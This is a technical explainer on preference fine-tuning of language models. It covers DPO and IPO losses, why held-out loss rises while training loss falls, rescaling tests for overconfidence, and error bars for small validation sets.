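# Training loss and validation loss in preference fine-tuning: telling overfitting from a mismatched objective

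## The two losses, the data split and what each curve measures

Preference fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training. Developers take prompts, attach two answers to each, mark one answer as better, and adjust the model's weights so that the better answers become more likely relative to the worse ones. A small project may have a few hundred or a few thousand pairs. Its developers hold some of them back, train on the rest for several passes, and plot the loss on both groups. Often the training loss falls until the end of the run, while the held-out loss flattens early and then rises. The developers then have to decide which checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) to keep.

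Some fine-tuning services decide automatically when to stop training. *Early stopping*, a page in Together AI's documentation, describes a common rule. The service measures the held-out loss at intervals, stops the job after two evaluations in a row without improvement (the default), and returns the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. In the page's example, a job planned for 120 steps reached its lowest held-out loss, 0.4213, at step 48, stopped at step 72, and returned the weights from step 48. The same rule applies to supervised and preference training. It is a good rule if the held-out loss tracks what the developers want from the model, and they can only judge that if they know what goes into the loss.

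### Preference pairs and the supervised loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). In an example from Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning*, a user asks about the rise of the Roman Empire. The preferred answer covers events from the founding of the city in 753 BCE to Augustus in 27 BCE, and the rejected one is a single sentence about military strength and alliances. Human annotators can label the pairs, but in most popular datasets a strong model rates the outputs of other models, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

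A language model assigns a probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights under training. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability for the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

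*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for demonstration data in general. Some implementations sum the loss over the tokens and others average it, so a 100-token answer with a log-likelihood of −120 has a loss of 120 in the summed form and 1.2 in the averaged form. The SFT loss does not use the rejected answer. It measures how much probability the model gives to one particular wording, so a model that puts its probability on an equally good answer in different words still has a high loss.

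### From a model of preferences to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) by simplifying an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no separate reward model. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

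The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. RLHF then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty:

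$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that developers usually make after SFT and before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the model $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and positive otherwise. The constant beta sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

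For any fixed reward function this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi_r$, the objective is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

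In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging, however, expresses the reward through the model. Let $g_r(x,y)$ stand for the gain of an answer over the reference model: its log-likelihood under $\pi_r$ minus its log-likelihood under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g_r(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the model under training in place of the optimum turns $g_r$ into $g_\theta$ and leaves the margin,

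$$m = \beta\,\big[g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

and the DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

Computing the loss requires four log-likelihoods per pair, one for each answer under each model, each summed over the answer's tokens. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 1.31 at a margin of −1, and it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. The gradient of the loss on a pair has the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so a pair's weight at a margin of 3 is about a tenth of its weight at a margin of zero.

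Beta sets the penalty for departing from the reference model in the RLHF objective and determines how much a relative gain in log-likelihood adds to the margin. At 0.1, the default in *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for an open-source implementation, the preferred answer must gain 10 units of log-likelihood relative to the rejected one to produce a margin of 1. At 0.5, a gain of 2 is enough. Together AI gives 0.05 to 0.9 as the useful range.

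The DPO derivation shows that the policy that minimizes the DPO loss also optimizes the RLHF objective if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough pairs to determine the rewards. This result isn't guaranteed to hold for a run on five hundred pairs that is stopped partway.

### Why a run starts at 0.693

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are the same network. Every answer has the same log-likelihood under both, so both gains in the margin are zero, and the loss is

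$$-\log \sigma(0) = -\log \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

This holds for every pair, whether training or held-out. The number is also a useful benchmark because it is the loss from giving every pair even odds. If the held-out average is above 0.693, the probabilities $\sigma(m)$ are worse than even odds by this measure, though most of the margins may still have the right sign.

Two defaults in the Hugging Face software ensure that the loss starts at 0.693. The reference model is the model as it was before training, and dropout is off. Dropout disables random units of a network during training, so two passes through identical weights would give different outputs. If the first logged value is far from 0.693, the usual explanations are a different reference model, a different preference loss or an extra term in the total.

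### One total made of two losses

That extra term is often the SFT loss. In general form, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the DPO loss or one of its relatives and $\alpha$ is a weight that the developers choose. The loss curve then shows one number made of two. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and that the averaged SFT loss on held-out pairs starts at 1.20, so that the total starts at 1.89. Later the total stands at 2.00. If that consists of a preference loss of 0.80 and an SFT loss of 1.20, the model predicts the labels of new pairs worse than it did at the start. If it consists of 0.55 and 1.45, the model predicts those labels better, and the preferred answers have become less likely. The plotted total is the same in both cases.

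Separate metrics resolve the ambiguity. Hugging Face logs the following during both training and evaluation:

| Logged name | What it measures |
|---|---|
| `loss` | The quantity under minimization, averaged over the logging interval |
| `rewards/chosen` | Beta times the log-likelihood that preferred answers have gained over the reference model |
| `rewards/rejected` | The same for rejected answers |
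| `rewards/margins` | The average margin |
| `rewards/accuracies` | The share of pairs with a positive margin |
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | Log-likelihoods under the trained model alone |

In these names, "reward" means the gain over the reference model multiplied by beta, not a judge's score. The list has no entry for the SFT part of a combined loss, but `logps/chosen` gives nearly the same information, because when it falls on held-out pairs, the SFT loss on those pairs is rising. Together AI's *Monitor a fine-tuning job* describes a similar set of metrics, with the prefixes `train/` and `eval/` for training and held-out pairs, and adds the KL divergence from the reference model.

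### Training, validation and test pairs

Developers usually divide the pairs into three sets. They use training pairs to fit the weights, validation pairs to make choices such as the checkpoint, $\beta$ and $\alpha$, and test pairs only after those choices are final. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains this split in terms of bias. Because the weights depend on the training pairs, the average loss on those pairs is a biased estimate of the loss on new ones. For a model that is already fixed, the average loss on withheld pairs is an unbiased estimate. But when developers pick the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, that loss is low partly by chance, so they need unused pairs to get an unbiased estimate.

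When data are too scarce for a separate validation set, the chapter recommends K-fold cross-validation. Developers split the data into K parts and train K times, validating on a different part each time, then average the results. Both cross-validation and a separate validation set assume that training and validation examples come independently from the same source. Preference data can violate that assumption without anyone noticing, for instance when pairs that share a prompt are divided between the training and validation sets.

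The validation gap is the loss on held-out pairs minus the loss on training pairs at the same checkpoint. Plotted curves show it only roughly, because the validation loss is measured at one checkpoint, while the Hugging Face software averages the training loss over an interval, ten steps by default, in which the weights keep changing. The software also computes the loss on each batch before the model has learned from that batch, so during the first pass through the data the training curve is close to a loss on new pairs. A large gap therefore doesn't normally appear in the plot until the second pass. To measure the gap itself, developers have to run a saved checkpoint over the training pairs again.

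The gap between training and validation DPO loss starts at exactly zero, because the loss on every pair starts at ln 2. The SFT loss may already have a gap at the start. When no SFT model is available to serve as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues train one on the preferred answers in the preference dataset. Those answers are then more likely than comparable held-out answers before preference training begins.

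Textbooks call a large or widening gap overfitting, meaning that the model fits the training data more closely than it fits the source of the data. In the classical account, more flexible models and fewer examples both widen the gap. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels, so a low training loss alone is no evidence that a model has found a pattern that holds elsewhere. But *Generalization* also warns against treating the gap as a problem in itself, since the best deep-learning models often do far better on training data than on held-out data. A checkpoint with a training loss of 0.10 and a validation loss of 0.50 has a gap eight times as wide as one with 0.55 and 0.60, but it predicts new labels better. A widening gap is no reason to stop training while the validation loss is still falling. A rising validation loss is more serious, at least if the loss measures the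 right thing.

### Pair accuracy, ranking accuracy and win rate

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which the software logs as `rewards/accuracies`. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher likelihood, with no reference model involved. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the trained model's generated answers to those of a fixed comparison model.

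The three measures can disagree on the same model. The table gives invented log-likelihoods for four held-out pairs, with beta set to 0.1. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the preferred answer.

| Pair | Reference model | Trained model | Margin | DPO loss | Margin positive? | Preferred answer likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −80, −20 | −76, −26 | 1.0 | 0.31 | yes | no |
| B | −60, −50 | −62, −57 | 0.5 | 0.47 | yes | no |
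| C | −40, −45 | −44, −55 | 0.6 | 0.44 | yes | yes |
| D | −30, −50 | −35, −48 | −0.7 | 1.10 | no | yes |

Pair accuracy is 75 percent, and ranking accuracy is 50 percent, the same as under the reference model. The average loss is 0.58, which is below 0.693. Pair A resembles the Roman Empire example: the preferred answer is much longer, and every further token lowers its likelihood. Training has cut its log-likelihood deficit from 60 to 50, which produces a clear positive margin, but the rejected answer is still far more likely. Suppose the trained model now writes its own answers to the four prompts, and a judge prefers its answer to the reference model's on one prompt. The win rate is 25 percent, which no one could have predicted from the table because it contains no answers written by the trained model.

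The two accuracies also differ in widely used models. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO on common preference datasets and found ranking accuracies mostly below 60 percent. They also proved that if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on that pair is 0.6 or less, the trained model ranks it correctly too. This result relies heavily on the condition about the reference model, which pairs A and B don't meet.

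Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice than pair accuracy, because users receive answers from the trained model and not from its ratio to a reference model. They still do not recommend it as a measure of quality. The win rate comes closest to measuring what developers usually want, but human judges are expensive and their verdicts vary with the pool of workers, while language models used as judges have known biases.

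The early-stopping rule relies on the validation loss alone. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) call this loss only a loose proxy for the quality of generated answers. A developer whose training and validation losses diverge therefore needs to determine whether the model fails on new preference pairs, and whether success on those pairs would mean better answers.

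## Why the preference loss rises on held-out pairs while it falls on training pairs

In the DPO loss, the sign of the margin $m$ gives the model's prediction of which answer the label favours, and its size gives the confidence of that prediction, because $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label. Training can improve the predictions while making the confidence less well calibrated, and a single loss curve doesn't show which has changed.

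### Direction and confidence

Take 100 held-out pairs. The margin has the right sign on 70 of them and the wrong sign on 30, and to keep the arithmetic simple every margin has the same size $s$. The average loss is then

$$L(s) = 0.7\,\log(1+e^{-s}) + 0.3\,\log(1+e^{s})$$

| Margin size | Confidence $\sigma(s)$ | Loss on a right pair | Loss on a wrong pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.624 |
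| 0.847 | 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.153 | 1.953 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.949 |

Pair accuracy is 70 percent in every row. The slope of the average loss with respect to the margin $s$ is $\sigma(s) - 0.7$, so the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 at a margin of 0.847, where confidence equals accuracy and the predictions are calibrated. At larger margins, the increase in loss on the 30 wrong pairs outweighs the decrease on the 70 right ones. At a margin of 1.8, the average loss returns to 0.693, its value before any training. At 3, it is far higher, although the model still predicts 70 of the 100 labels correctly.

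The column for right pairs also gives the training loss of a model that gets every training pair right with margins of that size. When its margins grow from 0.847 to 3, its training loss falls from 0.357 to 0.049. If the held-out margins grow at the same pace, the held-out loss rises from 0.611 to 0.949, even though the model is no worse at predicting labels.

### Why training does not stop at the best size

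Training would settle at 0.847 if the training pairs contained the same mixture of right and wrong signs, but they usually don't. Each pair appears once, with one label, and a large model can give every pair in a small set a positive margin. Such data are called separable. Once the model has separated them, enlarging all the margins lowers the loss on every training pair, so no finite margin size minimizes the loss. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the same result from the gradient, because the slope of the loss is negative at every margin.

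Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the consequences for the simplest case, a linear classifier with the logistic loss. They proved that the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the decision boundary approaches the one with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. The training loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps. But if the final boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

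The error rate can fall even as the validation loss rises. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the share of validation images it misclassified fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent. They advise developers to use the validation error rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

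The theorem covers linear classifiers and only special cases of deep networks. The direction of the weights also depends on the optimizer. In one of the paper's examples, the weights did not settle on the widest-gap boundary when trained with Adam, an adaptive method widely used for language models. But the weights have no best finite size because of the loss and the data, so the same is true of DPO whenever the model separates its training pairs.

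In a short run, the margins stay far from infinity. If only a pair's shrinking weight in the gradient determined how fast its margin grew, the margin would take about seventeen times as long to go from 3 to 6 as from 0 to 3. A few passes over a few hundred pairs may end at modest margins. But in the example, the held-out loss starts to rise at a margin of only 0.847.

Held-out margins move because training pairs resemble held-out ones. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derived the relation for a simplified case in which each answer is a single token and only the last layer of the network changes. The margin $\tilde m$ of a new pair then changes at the rate

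$$\frac{d\tilde m}{dt} \;\propto\; \frac{\beta^2}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\, a_i\, k_i$$

The sum runs over the $N$ training pairs. The factor $k_i$ measures how similar the prompt of training pair $i$ is to the new prompt in the network's internal representation. The factor $a_i$ is 2 if the training pair has the same preferred and rejected tokens as the new pair, −2 if they are reversed, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common. The new pair's margin therefore grows if its closest training pairs share its preference. If they have the opposite preference, its margin becomes more and more negative, and a slightly wrong prediction becomes confidently wrong.

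Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, add that DPO weights training pairs badly. A pair's weight depends on its margin over the reference model, not on whether the trained model ranks the two answers correctly. Suppose pairs A and D from the earlier table were training pairs. The trained model already gives D's preferred answer the higher likelihood, but D has a margin of −0.7. The model misranks A, which has a margin of 1.0. D's weight in the gradient is therefore about two and a half times A's. Deng and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean this excess weight on well-ranked pairs, rather than failure on new pairs.

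### Deterministic labels and the IPO loss

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) traced the runaway margins to the assumptions behind DPO. If everyone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the Bradley-Terry model can match that preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The exact solution of the RLHF problem then assigns the rejected answer zero probability for every value of beta, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect.

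Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look unanimous. If 80 percent of people prefer $y_w$ and the dataset holds one person's label, the observed share is either 100 percent or zero. With three labels, all three favour $y_w$ about half the time. DPO fits the observed share, so the optimal reward margin on such data is infinite even though the true preference is moderate.

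Chen and colleagues insist on this difference between a preference that everyone holds and a single person's label. They showed that if the true share $\alpha$ of raters is known and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum is finite:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

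Taking logarithms and multiplying by beta gives a margin of $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, or 1.39 when $\alpha$ is 0.8. Developers can rarely aim for this value because, according to Chen and colleagues, the vast majority of preference datasets in 2024 had one rater per pair or released only aggregated labels.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues changed the loss instead. RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed one. For labelled pairs this leads to a squared error, which in terms of the margin is

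$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Every training pair now has a target margin of 0.5, and overshooting it raises the loss. The target is a relative gain of 5 units of log-likelihood at a beta of 0.1 and 1 unit at a beta of 0.5, so beta still controls the distance from the reference model even when all the labels agree. If a pair occurs five times in the data, with four labels for one answer and one for the other, its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.3.

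The finite target limits confidence but does not prevent memorization, because a model can reach 0.5 on every training pair and still be wrong about new ones. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also present only slight evidence, from small simulations with three or four possible actions, no prompts and no language model. In these simulations, DPO ended close to certainty at every beta, while IPO stayed nearer to the reference policy as beta increased. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports a less favourable result for language models. Models trained with either DPO or IPO on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between assistant replies, did significantly worse on unrelated tests of commonsense and mathematics.

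A single beta for all pairs may be a poor compromise. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) reports earlier findings that pairs with an obvious difference in quality need a high beta to prevent overfitting, while pairs with a subtle difference need a low one for the model to learn the preference.

### Three causes of a rising held-out loss

Memorization changes the signs of held-out margins. The model learns features that happen to accompany the preferred answers in the training set, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, and applies them to new pairs. Suppose the margins in the 100-pair example stay at 0.847 in size, but the number with the correct sign drops from 70 to 60. The average loss then rises from 0.611 to 0.696. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and it lowers held-out accuracy, though on 100 pairs a change of a few points can easily be chance.

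When the model is overconfident, its accuracy on held-out pairs holds steady or improves while the loss on those pairs rises, as in the lower rows of the table.

Disputed or noisy labels set a lower limit to the held-out loss. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe each comparison by $\eta$, the probability that a label favours the first answer. The margin with the lowest expected loss is the log-odds $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, and even at that margin an expected loss remains:

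$$-\eta \log \eta - (1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$$

The lowest average loss a model can reach over many pairs is the entropy of the label, a measure of its unpredictability. If every comparison in a dataset divides raters 60 to 40, this minimum is 0.673. It is 0.611 at 70 to 30, 0.500 at 80 to 20 and 0.325 at 90 to 10. Rater disagreement also limits accuracy. When raters divide 80 to 20, a model can match at most 80 percent of labels on average, by always siding with the majority.

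A constant floor can't by itself make a loss curve rise. Noise adds to the rise through the other two causes. A model that fits mistaken labels in the training set learns false patterns, and once the margins are large, every minority label in the held-out set adds a large loss. With raters divided 90 to 10, a model that always ranks the majority's choice higher has an expected loss of 0.35 at a margin of 3 and 0.60 at a margin of 6.

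The 70-of-100 example fits two different situations. The 30 misses may be the model's mistakes on clean labels, in which case a better model could go well below 0.611. Or the model may be right about the majority view on all 100 pairs, with 30 labels from dissenting raters, in which case there is nothing to gain from further training. Accuracy and loss are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, developers need several labels for each pair.

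### What learning theory says about DPO

The entropy floor assumes that a model can choose the margin of every pair freely. DPO cannot, because it gives each answer one score, and each margin is the difference between two scores. For any three answers, the margins of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first must therefore add up to zero. Raters' preferences may not follow this rule. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C by 80 to 20 each time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two results imply a preference of 94 percent for A over C. The best scores then give an average loss of 0.518, slightly above the entropy floor of 0.500. If raters instead prefer C to A by 80 to 20, the preferences form a cycle. The best scores are then all equal, and the loss is 0.693, the same as for an untrained model.

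Wills and colleagues measure such violations by the triangle-curl, the average squared sum around random triples of answers. They proved that the violations raise the lowest loss DPO can reach by at most one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl. If the preference probabilities and the model's predictions both stay away from zero and one, the violations also raise that loss by at least some positive amount, however large the network is. So when held-out loss levels off early, the cause is not always too little data or too small a model.

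The same paper relates loss to accuracy. Let $L$ and $P$ be a model's expected loss and pair accuracy on new pairs, and $L^*$ and $P^*$ the best values that any predictor could reach. Then

$$P^* - P \le \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)}$$

Learning theorists call this a calibration inequality, although "calibration" here doesn't refer to the match between confidence and accuracy. A loss within 0.005 of the best possible value guarantees an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best, but a high loss guarantees very little about accuracy. If the example's labels really divide 70 to 30, the model with margins of 3 has a loss 0.338 above the best possible value. The inequality then allows its accuracy to be up to 82 points below the best, although its accuracy may in fact be the best possible.

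Wills and colleagues also bound the loss on new pairs after training on $n$ of them. Their bound is the sum of the network's limits, the triangle-curl and two finite-sample terms. One finite-sample term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and grows with the largest margin the model can produce. With 500 pairs, margins of up to 3 and 95 percent confidence, this term alone is 0.37, over half the starting loss of 0.693. The bound explains why limiting the margins helps, but it is too loose to predict the result of a small run. It also applies to networks with capped scores that minimize the training loss exactly, and it excludes unanimous preferences, the case Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worried about.

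Im and Li studied training that stops after a finite number of steps. In their model, the data consist of clusters of prompts, two for each concept, such as a personality trait. If the clusters are tight, contain enough examples and share few answer tokens, training reaches a point where every training margin is positive and none exceeds 1.10. They then bound the share of new pairs whose margin has the wrong sign. For $K$ concepts and $Q$ examples per cluster, the simplified bound is $2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires more than five billion examples per cluster even with one concept. The appendix has a tighter version.

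The qualitative prediction, that more concepts slow learning and more examples per concept speed it up, is more useful. Im and Li fine-tuned Llama 2 on statements that express up to 16 personas, with "yes" or "no" as the answers, and found that margins on both training and new statements grew more slowly as the number of personas increased. Their guarantee concerns the signs of margins early in training and doesn't cover the later phase, when confidence grows faster than accuracy.

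### The rescaling test and its limit

Developers can measure how much of a rise in held-out loss comes from confidence by adapting temperature scaling, a standard correction for classifiers, to preference pairs. Temperature scaling rescales all of a classifier's outputs by a single constant. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) shows a classifier that begins to overfit on the log-likelihood loss as training continues, and rescaling its outputs this way lowers that loss.

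1. Compute the margin of every validation pair at one checkpoint and divide the pairs into two halves, keeping pairs with the same prompt together.
2. On one half, find the positive multiplier $c$ that gives the lowest average of $\log(1+e^{-c\,m})$.
3. Multiply the margins in the other half by $c$ and compute their average loss.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

Multiplying every margin by the same positive number doesn't change any signs, so pair accuracy stays the same. This requires no retraining, because it is the same as computing the loss with a different beta. Fitting the multiplier on separate pairs from those used to measure the loss keeps the rescaled loss from looking too low. The table applies the test to the running example and ignores sampling error.

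| Checkpoint | Pair accuracy | Margin size | Measured loss | Best multiplier | Rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 0.847 | 0.611 | 1.00 | 0.611 |
| Late, excess confidence only | 70% | 3 | 0.949 | 0.28 | 0.611 |
| Late, memorized pairs as well | 60% | 3 | 1.249 | 0.14 | 0.673 |

If the rescaled loss is the same at the late checkpoint as at the early one, the whole rise in measured loss comes from excess confidence. If it is higher at the late checkpoint, the predictions themselves have become worse. In the last row, the rescaled loss has risen by 0.062, and excess confidence accounts for the other 0.576 of the measured loss.

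*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes a different criterion, which is to choose the multiplier that makes average confidence equal accuracy. When all margins have the same size, as here, both criteria give the same result. Real margins vary, and *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that one constant cannot correct errors in confidence that differ from example to example. A few confidently wrong pairs can therefore keep the rescaled loss high even when accuracy has not changed. The test also cannot distinguish a model's mistakes from disputed labels, because both produce the same loss.

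A more basic limit is that preference fine-tuning produces a language model rather than a classifier. Excess confidence doesn't change an image classifier's decisions, because the most probable class is the same before and after rescaling. That is why Soudry and colleagues could recommend ignoring the validation loss. A language model, however, generates text from the same probabilities that are used to calculate the margin. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 3 means that training has shifted the relative log-likelihood of the two answers by 30, which changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about ten trillion. A margin of 0.847 means a shift of about 8.5, or a factor of about 4,800. Rescaling the margins afterwards corrects the plotted value but doesn't change the model's weights.

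*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO tends to make a model overconfident in its own outputs because it fits the probability of a preference rather than the probability of an answer. *The Alignment Paradox* argues that if training widens the margins on pairs about facts missing from the reference model, without adding that knowledge, the model's confidence in its answers moves further from their accuracy. The paper proposes limiting the margin at the answer's first token, which mostly determines which candidate fact the model gives. This argument depends on the model's knowledge staying fixed, and it applies to factual answers rather than style or helpfulness.

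The damage that larger margins do to the answers depends on where the probability goes, including whether the preferred answers themselves become less likely. Only a comparison of generated answers can show how much damage there is. A developer who wants to avoid the excess has to change the model and not just the margins, by keeping an earlier checkpoint, using a loss with a finite target such as IPO, or training with a larger beta. A margin of 3 takes a shift of 6 units at a beta of 0.5, compared with 30 at a beta of 0.1.

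## How much a small validation set can show

A different 100 held-out pairs from the same source would give a different loss and accuracy, although the examples so far have treated both numbers as exact. In a small project, this sampling error is often larger than the change the developers want to detect.

### The error in accuracy and in loss

The standard error of a measurement is its typical distance from the value that an unlimited supply of pairs would give. For a pair accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs it is

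$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items marked right or wrong. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the accuracy. An accuracy of 70 percent on 100 pairs has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the interval runs from 61 to 79 percent.

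The standard error of the average loss also depends on the size of the margins. When every margin has the same size $s$, the losses on a wrong pair and a right pair differ by $s$, so the standard error of the average loss is $s$ times that of the accuracy. With 30 errors in 100 pairs, the loss's standard error is about 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.14 at a margin of 3. The table gives the half-width of the 95 percent interval at an accuracy of 70 percent.

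| Validation pairs | Accuracy | Loss at margin 0.5 | Loss at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9 points | ±0.04 | ±0.27 |
| 150 | ±7 points | ±0.04 | ±0.22 |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±0.02 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±0.01 | ±0.09 |

The validation loss is therefore both higher and noisier late in a run. At a margin of 3, the interval around the average loss of 0.949 runs from 0.68 to 1.22, which still includes the starting value of 0.693. Real margins vary in size, and a single pair with a margin of −12 adds 0.12 to the average over 100 pairs. Developers should therefore compute the standard deviation of the losses on individual pairs and divide it by $\sqrt{n}$.

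These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which makes them a little too narrow for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 items and found that nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, a method for proportions. For 70 right out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 60 to 78 percent, which is close to the normal interval. The choice matters more when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the normal interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent.

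Related pairs are a bigger problem. If 100 pairs come from 25 prompts, with four pairs each, and the model gets all four right or all four wrong on each prompt, the set holds only 25 independent observations and the interval widens from ±9 to ±18 points. Real cases fall between these two figures. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

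### Comparing checkpoints pair by pair

Two checkpoints evaluated on the same validation pairs share some sampling error, because a set with many hard pairs lowers both accuracies. Taking the difference between their scores on each pair, and computing the standard error from those differences, removes much of this shared error.

Suppose an early checkpoint gets 70 of 100 pairs right and a later one gets 74, because seven pairs changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. If the developers treat the two accuracies as results from separate sets, the 4-point difference has an interval of ±12 points. Comparing the checkpoints pair by pair narrows this to ±6, but the interval still includes zero. With so few changes, an exact sign test is safer than either interval. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about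 34 percent of the time. The smallest number of changes that can bring that chance below 5 percent is six, all in the same direction.

The loss can reveal a change that accuracy misses. Suppose the checkpoints described earlier, with margins of 0.847 and 3, get the same 70 pairs right. The loss rises by 0.338 between them, with a paired interval of ±0.19, which is good evidence of a rise. Between margins of 0.5 and 0.847, however, the loss falls by only 0.013, with an interval of ±0.03, and the developers would need about 560 pairs for the interval to exclude zero. So 100 pairs can show that a run has trained for much too long, but not which of several early checkpoints is best. The step at which an early-stopping rule finds its minimum depends partly on which pairs happen to be in the validation set.

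A smooth validation curve doesn't show that the loss estimate is precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises when a model writes a different answer each time, from data noise, which arises from the choice of test items. The validation curve uses the same items at every step, so it can't show data noise. The DPO validation loss has no prediction noise, because it is computed from the likelihoods of fixed answers. The curve can therefore look steady and still be 0.1 away from its value on a larger set.

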